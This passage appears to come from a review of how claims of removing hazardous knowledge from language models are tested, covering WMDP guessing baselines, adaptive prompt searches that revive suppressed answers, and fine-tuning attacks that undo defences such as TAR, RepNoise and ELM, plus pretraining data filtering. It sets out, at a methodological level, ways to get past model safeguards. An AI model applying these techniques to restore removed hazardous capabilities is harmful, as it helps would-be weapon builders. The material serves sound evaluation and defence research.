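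These estimates depend on the assumption about guessing, and many WMDP questions are easy to guess. According to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions. A model that knew no biology could therefore score 42% by always choosing the longest option, which is more than Das and Roy's treated model scored. The researchers also examined 172 questions that a small Gemma model answered correctly however the options were ordered. When they showed the model only the options, without the question text, it still got 39 of them right in every order.

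When a model sees only the answer options, some of its correct answers may still reflect knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, points out that a model can sometimes work out the question from the options and then answer it properly.

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged that 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions did not test dangerous knowledge. A method that removed only the dangerous knowledge would score about 30%. *SHRED* (2026) searched the forget texts supplied with WMDP for distinctive words from each correct answer. It found at least one such word for only 46% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. Even if a method erased those texts perfectly, the model could still answer many of the questions using knowledge from other sources.

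A model that had never learned the hazardous material would probably score above 25%. A method that lowers the score to 25% may have removed too much or disrupted the model's ability to take the test.

#### A knowledgeable model may score 25%

A model can also stop answering in the required format. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) found that Zephyr-7B treated with RMU replied with a valid letter only 40% of the time, and about 40% of those valid answers were right. The researchers scored the other 60% of replies at 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, which produced an overall score of about 30%. The accuracy on valid answers is only weak evidence of surviving knowledge, because the model may have kept the format mainly on the questions that RMU had affected least.

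Evaluators can avoid this problem by checking which of the four answer letters the model considers most probable, regardless of what it would have written. Jang and colleagues found that this method usually agreed with the written answers. But *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) notes that comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts is just as reasonable, and that the choice of method can change the conclusion about whether a capability has come back.

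A model may also have learned to avoid the right answer. For example, a model might know 40% of the answers on a four-option test, give a quarter of those correctly and avoid the rest. If it guesses on the other 60% of the questions, its expected score is 10% + 15% = 25%, the same as that of a model that knows nothing. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, checks for this by ranking the four options by probability and counting how often the correct one comes last. This should happen about a quarter of the time for a model that doesn't know the answers, and a much higher figure means that the model can still recognise them.

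*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model can score near chance without having the knowledge removed. Its method changes the model's activations at inference and leaves all the weights unchanged. On Zephyr-7B, WMDP cybersecurity accuracy fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU accuracy fell by less than a point. The WMDP score was closer to chance than RMU's on the same model, even though the knowledge was certainly still in the weights.

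People who want help with a weapon ask open-ended questions, not multiple-choice ones, and a model that has become bad at choosing the right letter might still write a correct explanation. *Deep Ignorance* identifies which WMDP biology questions can be asked without the answer options, and a removal claim should include results for those questions in that form.

### Prompts that bring answers back

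Researchers have tried to recover the missing answers by changing the prompt. In an early study, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two methods, including RMU, and concluded that neither made a model truly unlearn the material. Jang and colleagues extended this work to eight methods and three model families (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3). They reworded the WMDP biology questions in several ways, translated them, added worked examples or inserted irrelevant text.

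Most of this had little effect, except on a method called ELM. Zephyr-7B scored 66.5% before treatment and about 30% after ELM, but one type of irrelevant text raised the score to 57.3%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. Linear probes could also read the answers again when that text was present. ELM had therefore suppressed much of the knowledge rather than removing it, and an attacker could recover it without access to the weights.

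RMU and two other methods held up against all the prompts while keeping general ability mostly intact. Four more did too, but their general scores had fallen, so they may have resisted the prompts partly because the models had become less capable overall. Jang and colleagues describe RMU's result as robust knowledge removal. That claim is too strong, because they used a fixed list of prompt types and did not adapt them to the model's responses.

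#### REBEL's adaptive search

In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) used an adaptive search for prompts. A second language model writes many variants of a question, the search keeps those that bring the treated model closest to the right answer, and the second model then tries to improve them. The search allows up to five rounds and 4,220 prompts per question. They ran it on 100 WMDP biology questions against an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 treated with six methods. They compared the search with asking the plain question once and with sampling 1,000 answers without improving the prompt.

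| Unlearning method | Plain question | 1,000 samples | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDKNLL | 32% | 66% | 93% |
| UNDIAL | 26% | 51% | 85% |
| IDKDPO | 28% | 58% | 69% |
| NPO | 25% | 44% | 60% |
| SimNPO | 22% | 26% | 33% |
| GradDiff | 21% | 24% | 31% |

IDKNLL and IDKDPO train the model to say it does not know, so the knowledge unsurprisingly survives. Comparing NPO and SimNPO is more informative because they had nearly the same WMDP accuracy and regained capabilities at similar rates under retraining, yet the search recovered 60% of the answers from one and 33% from the other. Ordinary benchmark scores therefore do not reliably show which method will resist a determined user.

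The 93% figure is an unreliable measure of the share of answers the model retained, because the search is given the right letter and succeeds as soon as any prompt makes that letter the most probable. A model without the relevant knowledge would also eventually choose the right letter if its choice changed with the wording. Ten independent random guesses among four options have a 94% chance of including the right one. The prompt variants are far from independent, and the low figures for SimNPO and GradDiff show that the search does not always succeed, but an unknown part of each figure may still be luck.

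The rewriting can also change a question's meaning, as it does in some of the published examples. The answer choice scored as correct may then be wrong.

Rybak and colleagues could have checked for both problems by running the same search on a model that had never learned the material, but they report no such control. An easier check would be to aim the search at a wrong answer letter. If the search could get the model to choose that letter just as often, the success rate would be weak evidence of knowledge.

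Another test used free-text answers to 400 questions from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. Recovery rates ranged from 8% to 60% across seven methods. This is stronger evidence in one respect, because a model is unlikely to guess a fact about an invented person. But the model that writes the prompts is again given the answer. It is instructed not to reveal the answer, yet in one published example its prompts name the city that the target model was supposed to have forgotten.

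Together, the two studies show that some unlearning methods, most clearly ELM, only suppress knowledge. The methods that withstood the studies' tests may also have suppressed it rather than removed it.

### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the ICML machine learning conference, that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models. They would reserve it for exact unlearning, where the standard is a model retrained without the data, and for close approximations. They consider preventing harmful answers a different goal because someone has to decide what knowledge to remove. For example, a developer who wants a model to forget bomb-making must decide whether it should also forget the underlying chemistry, and the training data does not determine the answer.

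By this standard, WMDP measures suppression of a capability. Yoon and colleagues classify RMU as "internal representation obfuscation", close to what Li and colleagues suspected about their own method, and say the wording matters because it affects which methods look successful. If a paper claims deletion but tests only whether the model fails to answer, the method that blocks answers most reliably will appear best at deletion.

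Yoon and colleagues' main example is a model trained without permission on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems. After "unlearning", the model refuses to answer those problems but keeps the general improvement in mathematics that it gained from the solutions. It would pass a test that reuses the original problems. Yoon and colleagues therefore ask for capability-level probes, which are new tasks that share no questions with the forget set but depend on the ability the model gained from the data. They also want researchers to compare the treated model with a stated reference model, ideally one retrained without the data. If that is too expensive, researchers can use a smaller retrained model or an earlier checkpoint, provided they explain what it approximates.

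For evaluating removal claims, the paper's most useful demand is for capability-level probes. In biology, such a probe might test whether a model can find the mistake in an unfamiliar laboratory procedure, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

The proposed definition is less helpful here because it concerns a list of documents, while a developer worried about biological weapons cares about what the model can do. Yoon and colleagues accept that a retrained model may still know the deleted material from other sources, and they say that stricter goals belong to policy. They also see keeping "unlearning" as a general term with qualifiers as a reasonable compromise, if each qualifier comes with a stated guarantee and suitable evidence. That seems more likely to be adopted than a ban on a word that hundreds of papers already use.

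### When blocking the output is enough

Yoon and colleagues agree that preventing disclosure is often enough when the aim is only to control outputs. The argument is strongest for a closed-weight model that people use by sending text to an API and getting text back. If no prompt can bring out the dangerous material, it makes little difference to these users whether the weights still contain it. Li and colleagues designed their main test around an attacker with this kind of access.

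Suppression also has a practical advantage, because much of the knowledge is useful to defenders. Li and colleagues suggest serving the treated model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. A company that sells fine-tuning can apply unlearning again after a customer trains the model and before the customer uses it.

This argument does not cover open-weight models or stolen weights, and it makes the evidence from prompting more important. ELM would have looked successful if it had been tested only with plain questions. Developers who rely on suppression should test it with adaptive attacks and say in the model card that they have blocked the capability.

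### The strongest claim these tests can support

Benchmark questions and prompts can at most support a claim that a model resists people who can only send text. With invented figures, an author might write: "The treated model scored 31% on all 1,273 WMDP biology questions, compared with 64% before treatment and 30% for a model that never learned the material. The results were similar without answer options. An adaptive search of 4,000 prompts per question recovered no more answers from the treated model than from the one that never learned the material."

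None of the studies above reports all of this. Without results from the model that never learned the material, the author cannot say how much of the remaining 31% comes from guessing. An author who omits the adaptive search can claim only that the score fell under the prompts used. Xu and colleagues write that missing tests "leave claims unsupported".

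## Tests that try to train the capability back

An attacker who has a model's weights can retrain it on the material that its developer tried to remove, without relying on a clever prompt. A claim that a capability is hard to restore therefore needs a relearning test. Researchers have run many of these tests since 2024, and the capability has usually come back much sooner than the defence's developers reported. It is harder to tell whether the retraining uncovered knowledge still in the model or taught it something new.

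### How a relearning test works

The tester retrains the treated model and an untreated copy in the same way. The untreated copy shows how capable the attacker's model would be without the intervention. A third model that never learned the material would also help, but testers rarely have one because somebody has to train it from scratch.

The tester then chooses the training data and the budget. An attacker might have texts on the dangerous subject, texts on related but harmless subjects, or only general text, and a defence can hold against one of these and fail against another. Testers usually measure the budget in steps, each of which updates the model's weights once using a batch of examples. The learning rate controls the size of each update. An attacker can try several settings and keep the best result, so a good test does the same.

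The tester scores the models at intervals during the retraining, using questions that do not appear in the training data. Otherwise, a higher score might only mean that the model had memorised the answers. The tester also needs to measure general ability, because a model that has regained its knowledge of biology but can no longer write a coherent paragraph is of little use to an attacker. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful only if the score on the forbidden subject ends above one threshold and the score on ordinary tasks ends above another.

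Plotting the held-out score against the amount of retraining shows how much retraining it takes to bring the capability back. The figures below are invented and assume a biology test with four options per question.

| Training steps | Treated model | Untreated twin | Model that never learned the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 65% | 29% |
| 50 | 41% | 66% | 31% |
| 200 | 62% | 66% | 36% |
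| 1,000 | 65% | 67% | 48% |

In this example, about 200 steps of training undo nearly all of the treatment. The same training brings the model that never learned the material to only 36%, so most of the treated model's recovery probably comes from knowledge that was still in its weights. Without the last column, the tester could not explain why 200 steps were enough. Stopping at 50 steps would have made the defence look fairly strong.

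### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Łucki and colleagues (2024) showed that very little retraining could restore a removed capability. According to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, their model scored 29.9% on the WMDP biology questions after RMU. When they retrained it on five samples from the retain set, the material it was supposed to keep, its score rose to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy from models treated with three unlearning methods.

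Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prepare a model for such attacks. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), begins with an unlearning step similar to RMU. It then runs 750 rounds of further training. In each round, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, and the training procedure adjusts the original so that the attack would have worked less well. Writing θ for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, TAR minimises

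λ₁ · (average over attacks of *L*_resist(attack(θ))) + λ₂ · *L*_retain(θ)

*L*_resist is low when the attacked copy still handles hazardous text badly. *L*_retain is low when the model predicts harmless text well and its activations on that text stay close to what they were. The two λs set the balance between these aims. Computing exactly how each original weight affects the copy 64 steps later would take a lot of computation, so TAR approximates by computing the correction at the attacked copy and applying it directly to the original.

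Tamirisa and colleagues tried using the attacker's own training objective, with the sign reversed, as *L*_resist. The model learned to disrupt the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker soon recovered. They had more success rewarding high entropy, meaning that the attacked copy spreads its probability evenly over many possible next words when it reads hazardous text. This eventually held for all 64 simulated steps.

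They tested the finished models against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives WMDP accuracy before the attacks and the average after them, along with accuracy on the MMLU subjects the model was meant to keep.

| Subject | WMDP, no defence | WMDP with RMU, before and after attacks | WMDP with TAR, before and after attacks | Other subjects, no defence and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
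| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

On these figures, TAR was far more resistant than RMU, but it lowered general accuracy by about 11 points. An average over attacks is a poor summary of a security test, though, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. For example, if 20 attacks left the biology score at 28% and the other six restored it to 59%, the average would still be about 35%. Tamirisa and colleagues also charted the result of each attack, which is more useful. They acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against some learning rates not used in its training and against methods that train only a few parameters.

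### Small changes that overturned the results

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, which trains a model so that its activations on harmful requests resemble random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of the harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers. Qi and colleagues chose these defences partly because both papers clearly defined the attacker and stated what would count as failure. They attacked the developers' released models only by fine-tuning, as the original papers had.

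The original RepNoise test used a fixed order of training examples and no other randomness, so repeating it would have given the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times. At two of the three main learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as the undefended Llama-2 model. The published results were genuine, since they fell within the range of the new ones, but they didn't show how widely results could vary. An attacker could defeat the defence by reshuffling the examples and running the attack a few more times.

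Changing the random seed was also enough to break TAR. Qi and colleagues then used a different implementation of the same training procedure, altered the training schedule, trained on the retain texts and reworded the template around the test questions. These small changes sometimes produced drastically different results. Rewording the template is the most problematic for a removal claim because it doesn't change the weights, so if it raises the score, the model already had the knowledge.

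Qi and colleagues record that the TAR paper then claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A later version, which cites their study and acknowledges several of its authors, claims "hundreds of steps" instead. The narrower claim is much easier to defend but less reassuring to anyone deciding whether to release a model.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers limit their claims as manufacturers of safes do. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not cover other tools or a longer attempt. A similar removal claim would name the types of retraining, the budget and the number of attempts.

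### Lost refusal and lost knowledge

Although both appear under the heading of tamper resistance, the RepNoise test measures how often the retrained model complies with harmful requests, while the main TAR test measures how well it answers technical questions. A model can start complying again without any change in its knowledge, and many harmful requests, such as one for an abusive message, need no specialist knowledge.

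Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that pretrained models already contain a good deal of harmful knowledge, so attackers often fine-tune them to remove refusals rather than to add capabilities. A test that ends with a compliant model therefore shows that the refusals were fragile, but not whether an attempt to remove dangerous biology knowledge succeeded, because the model might comply and get the biology wrong.

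Papers often merge removing a capability with training a model to refuse. RepNoise aims to remove harmful information from the model, but its developers judged it mainly by refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues test the two separately, and the results differ a lot. In the refusal version of TAR, jailbreaking prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time after tampering, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. That improvement is small, and quoting TAR's results on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, as evidence for it would be misleading.

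Kuo and colleagues found that some defences fail without any retraining, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance.

### Recovering biology scores in dozens of steps

Defences have done no better in newer tests of lost knowledge. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama-3.1-8B models that had undergone nine earlier treatments, including RepNoise, which Rosati had helped to develop. They did three runs at each of five learning rates and counted the steps until the model scored above 60% on the WMDP biology questions. Runs that did not pass 60% ended at about 510 steps.

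| Treatment | Score at release | Final score at the slowest learning rate | Fewest steps to pass 60% at any rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 60.7% | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 60.7% | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% | 23 |
| RR | 25.1% | 59.5% | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% | 30 |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | 49.9% | 30 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% | 40 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | 45.6% | 43 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 44.4% | 50 |
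| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% | 66 |

The step counts are averages over the three runs. TAR was the most resistant of the nine, but it lasted only 66 steps at the attacker's best setting. Only a model with filtered pretraining data lasted longer. At the slowest learning rate, TAR still scored 30.7% when the runs ended, so a tester who used only that rate could have reported near-complete resistance. TAR did have an effect at that rate, since the untreated model lasted only 93 steps, but an attacker would not choose that rate.

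The untreated model started at 48.2% and passed 60% within ten steps, which is too little training to teach it much biology. Tamirisa and colleagues had measured 70.5% for the closely related Llama-3-8B-Instruct without any retraining. Most likely, the untreated model already had the knowledge to answer many of the questions, and the training quickly improved its test-taking. If so, some of the treated models' gains also came from better test-taking, and the step counts do not measure only how fast knowledge returned.

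### Seventy-two runs against six defences

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, studied the loss of refusal on a larger scale and asked what happens if the attacker keeps training. They surveyed fifteen defences and argue that each one protects against a limited model of the attacker, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack (64 steps in TAR). Simulating longer attacks cannot solve the problem, because the attacker chooses the training budget after the developer has finalised the defence and released the model.

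The researchers then applied six of the defences to four open-weight models (Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B). They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful requests and answers at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total, and gave the undefended models the same training. Each run went through the examples three times, in 3,375 steps, and saved 21 versions of the model along the way. An automated judge rated how useful each version's answers to 1,000 held-out harmful requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers measured general ability with 600 questions from four standard benchmarks. They plotted every saved version, which follows advice from Carlini and colleagues' research on adversarial examples to check whether a longer attack does better.

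All 72 defended models were more harmful after retraining than at release, by 0.372 on average. The smallest increase was only 0.022, so the 72 include runs where the defence largely held. The stronger evidence against the defences comes from Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, where they made almost no difference after three passes through the data. All six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

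Other cases were less clear-cut. These are also from the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability, release and end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

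Vaccine failed outright, since the attacker ended up with a more harmful and more capable model. CTRAP is supposed to make harmful training damage the model. It did, but the attacker's model lost only seven points of general ability. The attack on VAA with Qwen3 was much less successful. The model became somewhat harmful, but its general score fell to roughly the level of guessing on four-option questions.

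VAA on Zephyr is the one real exception, and it held at all three learning rates. But the defended model was much less capable at release, scoring 0.425 on general ability compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. Its low harmfulness score may partly reflect this weakness, because the judge scores how useful an answer is and weaker models tend to give less useful answers. Casper and colleagues find that defences that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to come with large losses in general knowledge and fluency.

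The study has other limits. Each run used a single random seed, although Qi and colleagues had shown how much seeds can matter. The attacker trained on the same 9,000 examples three times, so the runs show the effect of longer training but not of more data. Zloczower and colleagues built the defended models themselves, so a defence's developers could object that they would have tuned it better. The researchers adapted one of the six defences from a method for unlearning WMDP biology, using it to suppress harmful answers in general. Its failure here is weak evidence about how well the original method removes biology knowledge.

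### Thousands of examples or several hundred steps

Developers of defences often report that their models resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues reviewed second-party tests, in which researchers re-evaluate a defence they did not build, and found that the best defence resisted only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Leading unlearning methods have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps.

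The two figures use different units, examples and steps, and converting between them requires the batch size. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples takes 1,250 steps in batches of eight, as in the 72-run study, but only about 156 in batches of 64, as in several of the attacks on TAR. A defence that withstands "10,000 examples" in its developers' test and "several hundred steps" in someone else's may therefore have done equally well in both. For TAR, there is a real gap even when both figures are in steps. Its developers first claimed resistance to 5,000 steps, but Rosati and colleagues needed 66 to overcome it, though they used different data and settings.

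Developers may overestimate a defence's resistance to retraining without being dishonest. They usually stop improving it when it withstands the attacks they have thought of, and then report the results of those attacks, while other researchers look for an attack that works. Retests may be biased in the other direction, because one that confirms a defence makes a less interesting paper than one that breaks it. In 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues proposed one of the newest defences, which tries to shut off the parts of a network that would learn a forbidden subject, and reported that it resists retraining better than older methods on WMDP and TOFU. Readers should treat this as a developer's own result, as they should have treated TAR's in 2024.

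A developer could avoid most of the confusion over units by reporting the number of distinct examples, the batch size, the number of training steps, the amount of compute used and how many settings the testers tried. These figures still leave out the work of finding suitable training data, which may be the attacker's largest obstacle. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle this is. A test that starts with a well-prepared dataset assumes that the attacker already has one.

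### Whether retraining teaches the capability anew

A capability that appears after retraining may not have been in the model beforehand. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* tests this possibility with TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors. The researchers turned it into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model that came out before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. The model's accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, although it could not have known about these authors. The researchers attribute the gain to accidental patterns in the benchmark. In an ordinary relearning test, the same gain would have looked like recovered knowledge.

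In a second example, Li, Wang and colleagues took a model that had never seen certain facts about 20 invented authors, treated it with several unlearning methods and then trained it on those facts. On a scale that measures how readily a model reproduces a text, the version treated with NPO rose from 0.112 to 0.326 and the one treated with RMU from 0.032 to 0.257. All of this was new learning, so a rising score on the facts used for retraining is not evidence that any knowledge survived unlearning.

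The scoring method also affects how much capability retraining appears to restore. In the WMDP biology experiments in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, retraining restored the original accuracy when models were scored on answer letters, but restored less of it when they were scored on full answer texts, particularly for models treated with NPO. Part of the apparent recovery may have been in the ability to pick letters.

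The paper recommends that testers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much new information the test may put into the model. In its worked example, a 100-token prompt raised a treated model's accuracy on WMDP biology to almost 55%. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a prompt can carry about 100 × log₂(32,000), or 1,500 bits. Recording the right option for 55% of roughly 1,300 questions takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits. The prompt could therefore in principle have contained the answers, but Łucki and colleagues had constructed it using fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how it could have picked up the answers to the rest. The calculation gives an upper limit on what a test could teach the model, and the test may teach it far less. The same reasoning supports their retraining result, since five samples of retain text can hardly have taught a model the answers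 to more than a thousand biology questions.

#### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger had already proposed a way around this problem. The tester collects facts that the model knows and that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. The developer's method unlearns all of them. The tester then retrains the model on four fifths of the facts and asks about the remaining fifth. Retraining on the year of one event cannot teach the model the year of another, but it can undo a general habit of withholding such answers. If accuracy on the remaining fifth recovers, those facts must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

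These tests fit a strict definition of removal. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the model had learned that date. If unlearning had really removed the date, the weights afterwards would not be predictably different. Formally, *I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0, where θ is the trained weights, *U* is the unlearning method, *Y* is the correct answer, and *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much the unlearned weights reveal about the answer.

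Deeb and Roger used historical dates, groups of MMLU subjects and a version of WMDP from which they had taken out overlapping questions. In each case, they retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157. They compared the treated model with its untreated twin after giving both the same retraining:

recovery rate = (treated model's accuracy on the remaining facts) / (untreated model's accuracy on the same facts)

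The rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested, when each was set to reduce the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. This figure somewhat overstates the recovery because the treated and untreated models' accuracies both include lucky guesses. If the untreated model scored 65% on four-option questions, a rate of 88% would mean that the treated model scored about 57% after retraining. Subtracting 25 points from each score for guessing would put the recovery at about 80%. A model that had recovered nothing would still have a rate of 38%. Even with this correction, the evidence is strong that most of the information remained in the weights.

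They also tested unlearning on invented birthdays, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. Their results suggest that unlearning looks more robust on facts taught this way than on facts from pretraining. TOFU's invented authors raise the same concern, so good results on such benchmarks may overstate how well a method achieves its real purpose of removing knowledge acquired in pretraining.

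The approach depends on the facts being independent, and the Phi-1.5 experiment shows how easily hidden patterns can get into the data. Testers can check for these patterns by giving the same retraining to a model that never learned any of the facts and seeing whether its accuracy on the remaining fifth rises. A poor recovery is harder to interpret than a good one, because a different attack might have recovered more of the facts.

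How much the objection matters depends on the claim. Someone who downloads an open-weight model does not care whether retraining revives an old capability or creates a new one, so a developer who claims that recovery is hard has to count both. The distinction matters for a developer who claims that the information is absent, and Deeb and Roger's test is better for that claim. It works less well for skills. They removed skill-based questions from WMDP because practice on one problem can make a model better at another, and finding software flaws is a skill of this kind. For such capabilities, testers need to give the same retraining to the treated model and to a model that never learned the skill, then compare the two.

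## Experiments that train models with and without the dangerous data

A few research groups have trained a comparison model that never learned the dangerous material, which most relearning tests lack. They train two models from scratch in the same way, except that they filter the dangerous material out of one model's data. If the two models then differ by more than chance variation between training runs, the filter caused the difference. Comparing finished products, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and o4-mini, cannot isolate the cause in this way.

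The researchers have to keep the rest of the training the same. A filter shrinks the dataset, so they need to replace the discarded text or repeat some of what is left. Otherwise the filtered model will also have had less training. Ideally they would train several pairs of models, because training is partly random, but the cost usually limits them to one pair.

### Deep Ignorance

The most detailed experiment of this kind on dangerous biology is *Deep Ignorance*, which researchers at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute published in August 2025 and revised in February 2026. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and the last 50 billion from a mixture with many more scientific papers and practice questions. The computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000.

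#### The filter and what it removed

The full filter has two stages. The first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model picked out of biology papers in the WMDP forget set. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data without further checks, as about 92% of the web pages did. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents checks the rest, and the ones it flags are discarded. Building and running both stages took 0.83% as much computing as training one model.

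The researchers focused on two versions of the filter. The strong filter discards every document with two or more of the terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the web pages and 9.36% of the final mixture. The weak filter treats the web pages the same way but uses the classifier on the final mixture, where it removed 4.96%.

These shares do not measure how much hazardous text the data contained. On labelled test documents, the term list caught 98% of the relevant ones, but 42% to 56% of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. With a more lenient classifier setting, the two-stage filter discarded only 0.94% of the web pages.

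#### Scores before any attack

To reduce lucky guessing, the researchers dropped 405 WMDP biology questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version of the test that never shows the model the options together and instead compares the probability the model assigns to each answer.

| Model | Biology questions with options | Biology questions without options | Average of four general tests |
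|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier used throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models scored about the same as guessing when questions came without answer options, but beat guessing by nine or ten points when the questions included them. They may have kept some knowledge, or learned tricks for multiple-choice tests that still worked after the easiest questions were removed. To check whether the filtered model was just less used to the format, the researchers gave it and the unfiltered model almost 99,000 practice questions. Both scores rose by about two points, so the gap remained.

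General ability hardly changed on average, but on one of the four general tests the weakly filtered model scored seven points higher than the unfiltered one. With a single run of each version, it is hard to tell whether the replacement documents or chance caused the difference.

#### Training the knowledge back in

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set. Two passes through the papers took about 10,000 steps in batches of 16 and covered 305 million tokens. Two runs changed all the weights, and two changed only a small set of added weights. The filtered models were still resistant to this fine-tuning when the runs ended.

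The researchers also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains a finished model to scramble its activations when it reads harmful text. It did slightly better than filtering on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, but fine-tuning undid it far sooner. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid it, while the same training left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. The researchers reported that filtering outperformed such methods by more than a factor of ten.

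This result is more impressive because the fine-tuning papers included some that the question-writers had used, which should have helped the attacker. But the filter's list of terms came from the same collection, so the filter may work better on the test than against the real danger. The attack also used only one learning rate, and Rosati and colleagues found that this setting can determine whether a defence appears to hold. A challenge to the durability result appeared in October 2026.

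The researchers accept that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get. WMDP's developers spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and questions, even though they are only proxies.

#### Documents in the prompt

Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, as did the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts this way, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

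The researchers point out that an attacker with a search tool could read the papers directly, so the model might add little. That seems right if the attacker only needs to look up a fact, but less certain if they need to apply it to a practical problem.

### Anthropic's 33% reduction

Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) in the same month. The researchers used a classifier to score training documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and discarded those above a threshold. They pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of documents.

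Their opening summary reports that filtering reduced accuracy on a harmful-capabilities test by 33%, relative to chance. The test consists of multiple-choice questions from WMDP. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. To get the 33%, Chen and colleagues count only the part of each score above the 25% expected from guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

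The filtered model scored 30.8%, 2.9 percentage points below the unfiltered model's 33.7%. This is a 33% reduction in the above-chance score and a 9% reduction in the full score.

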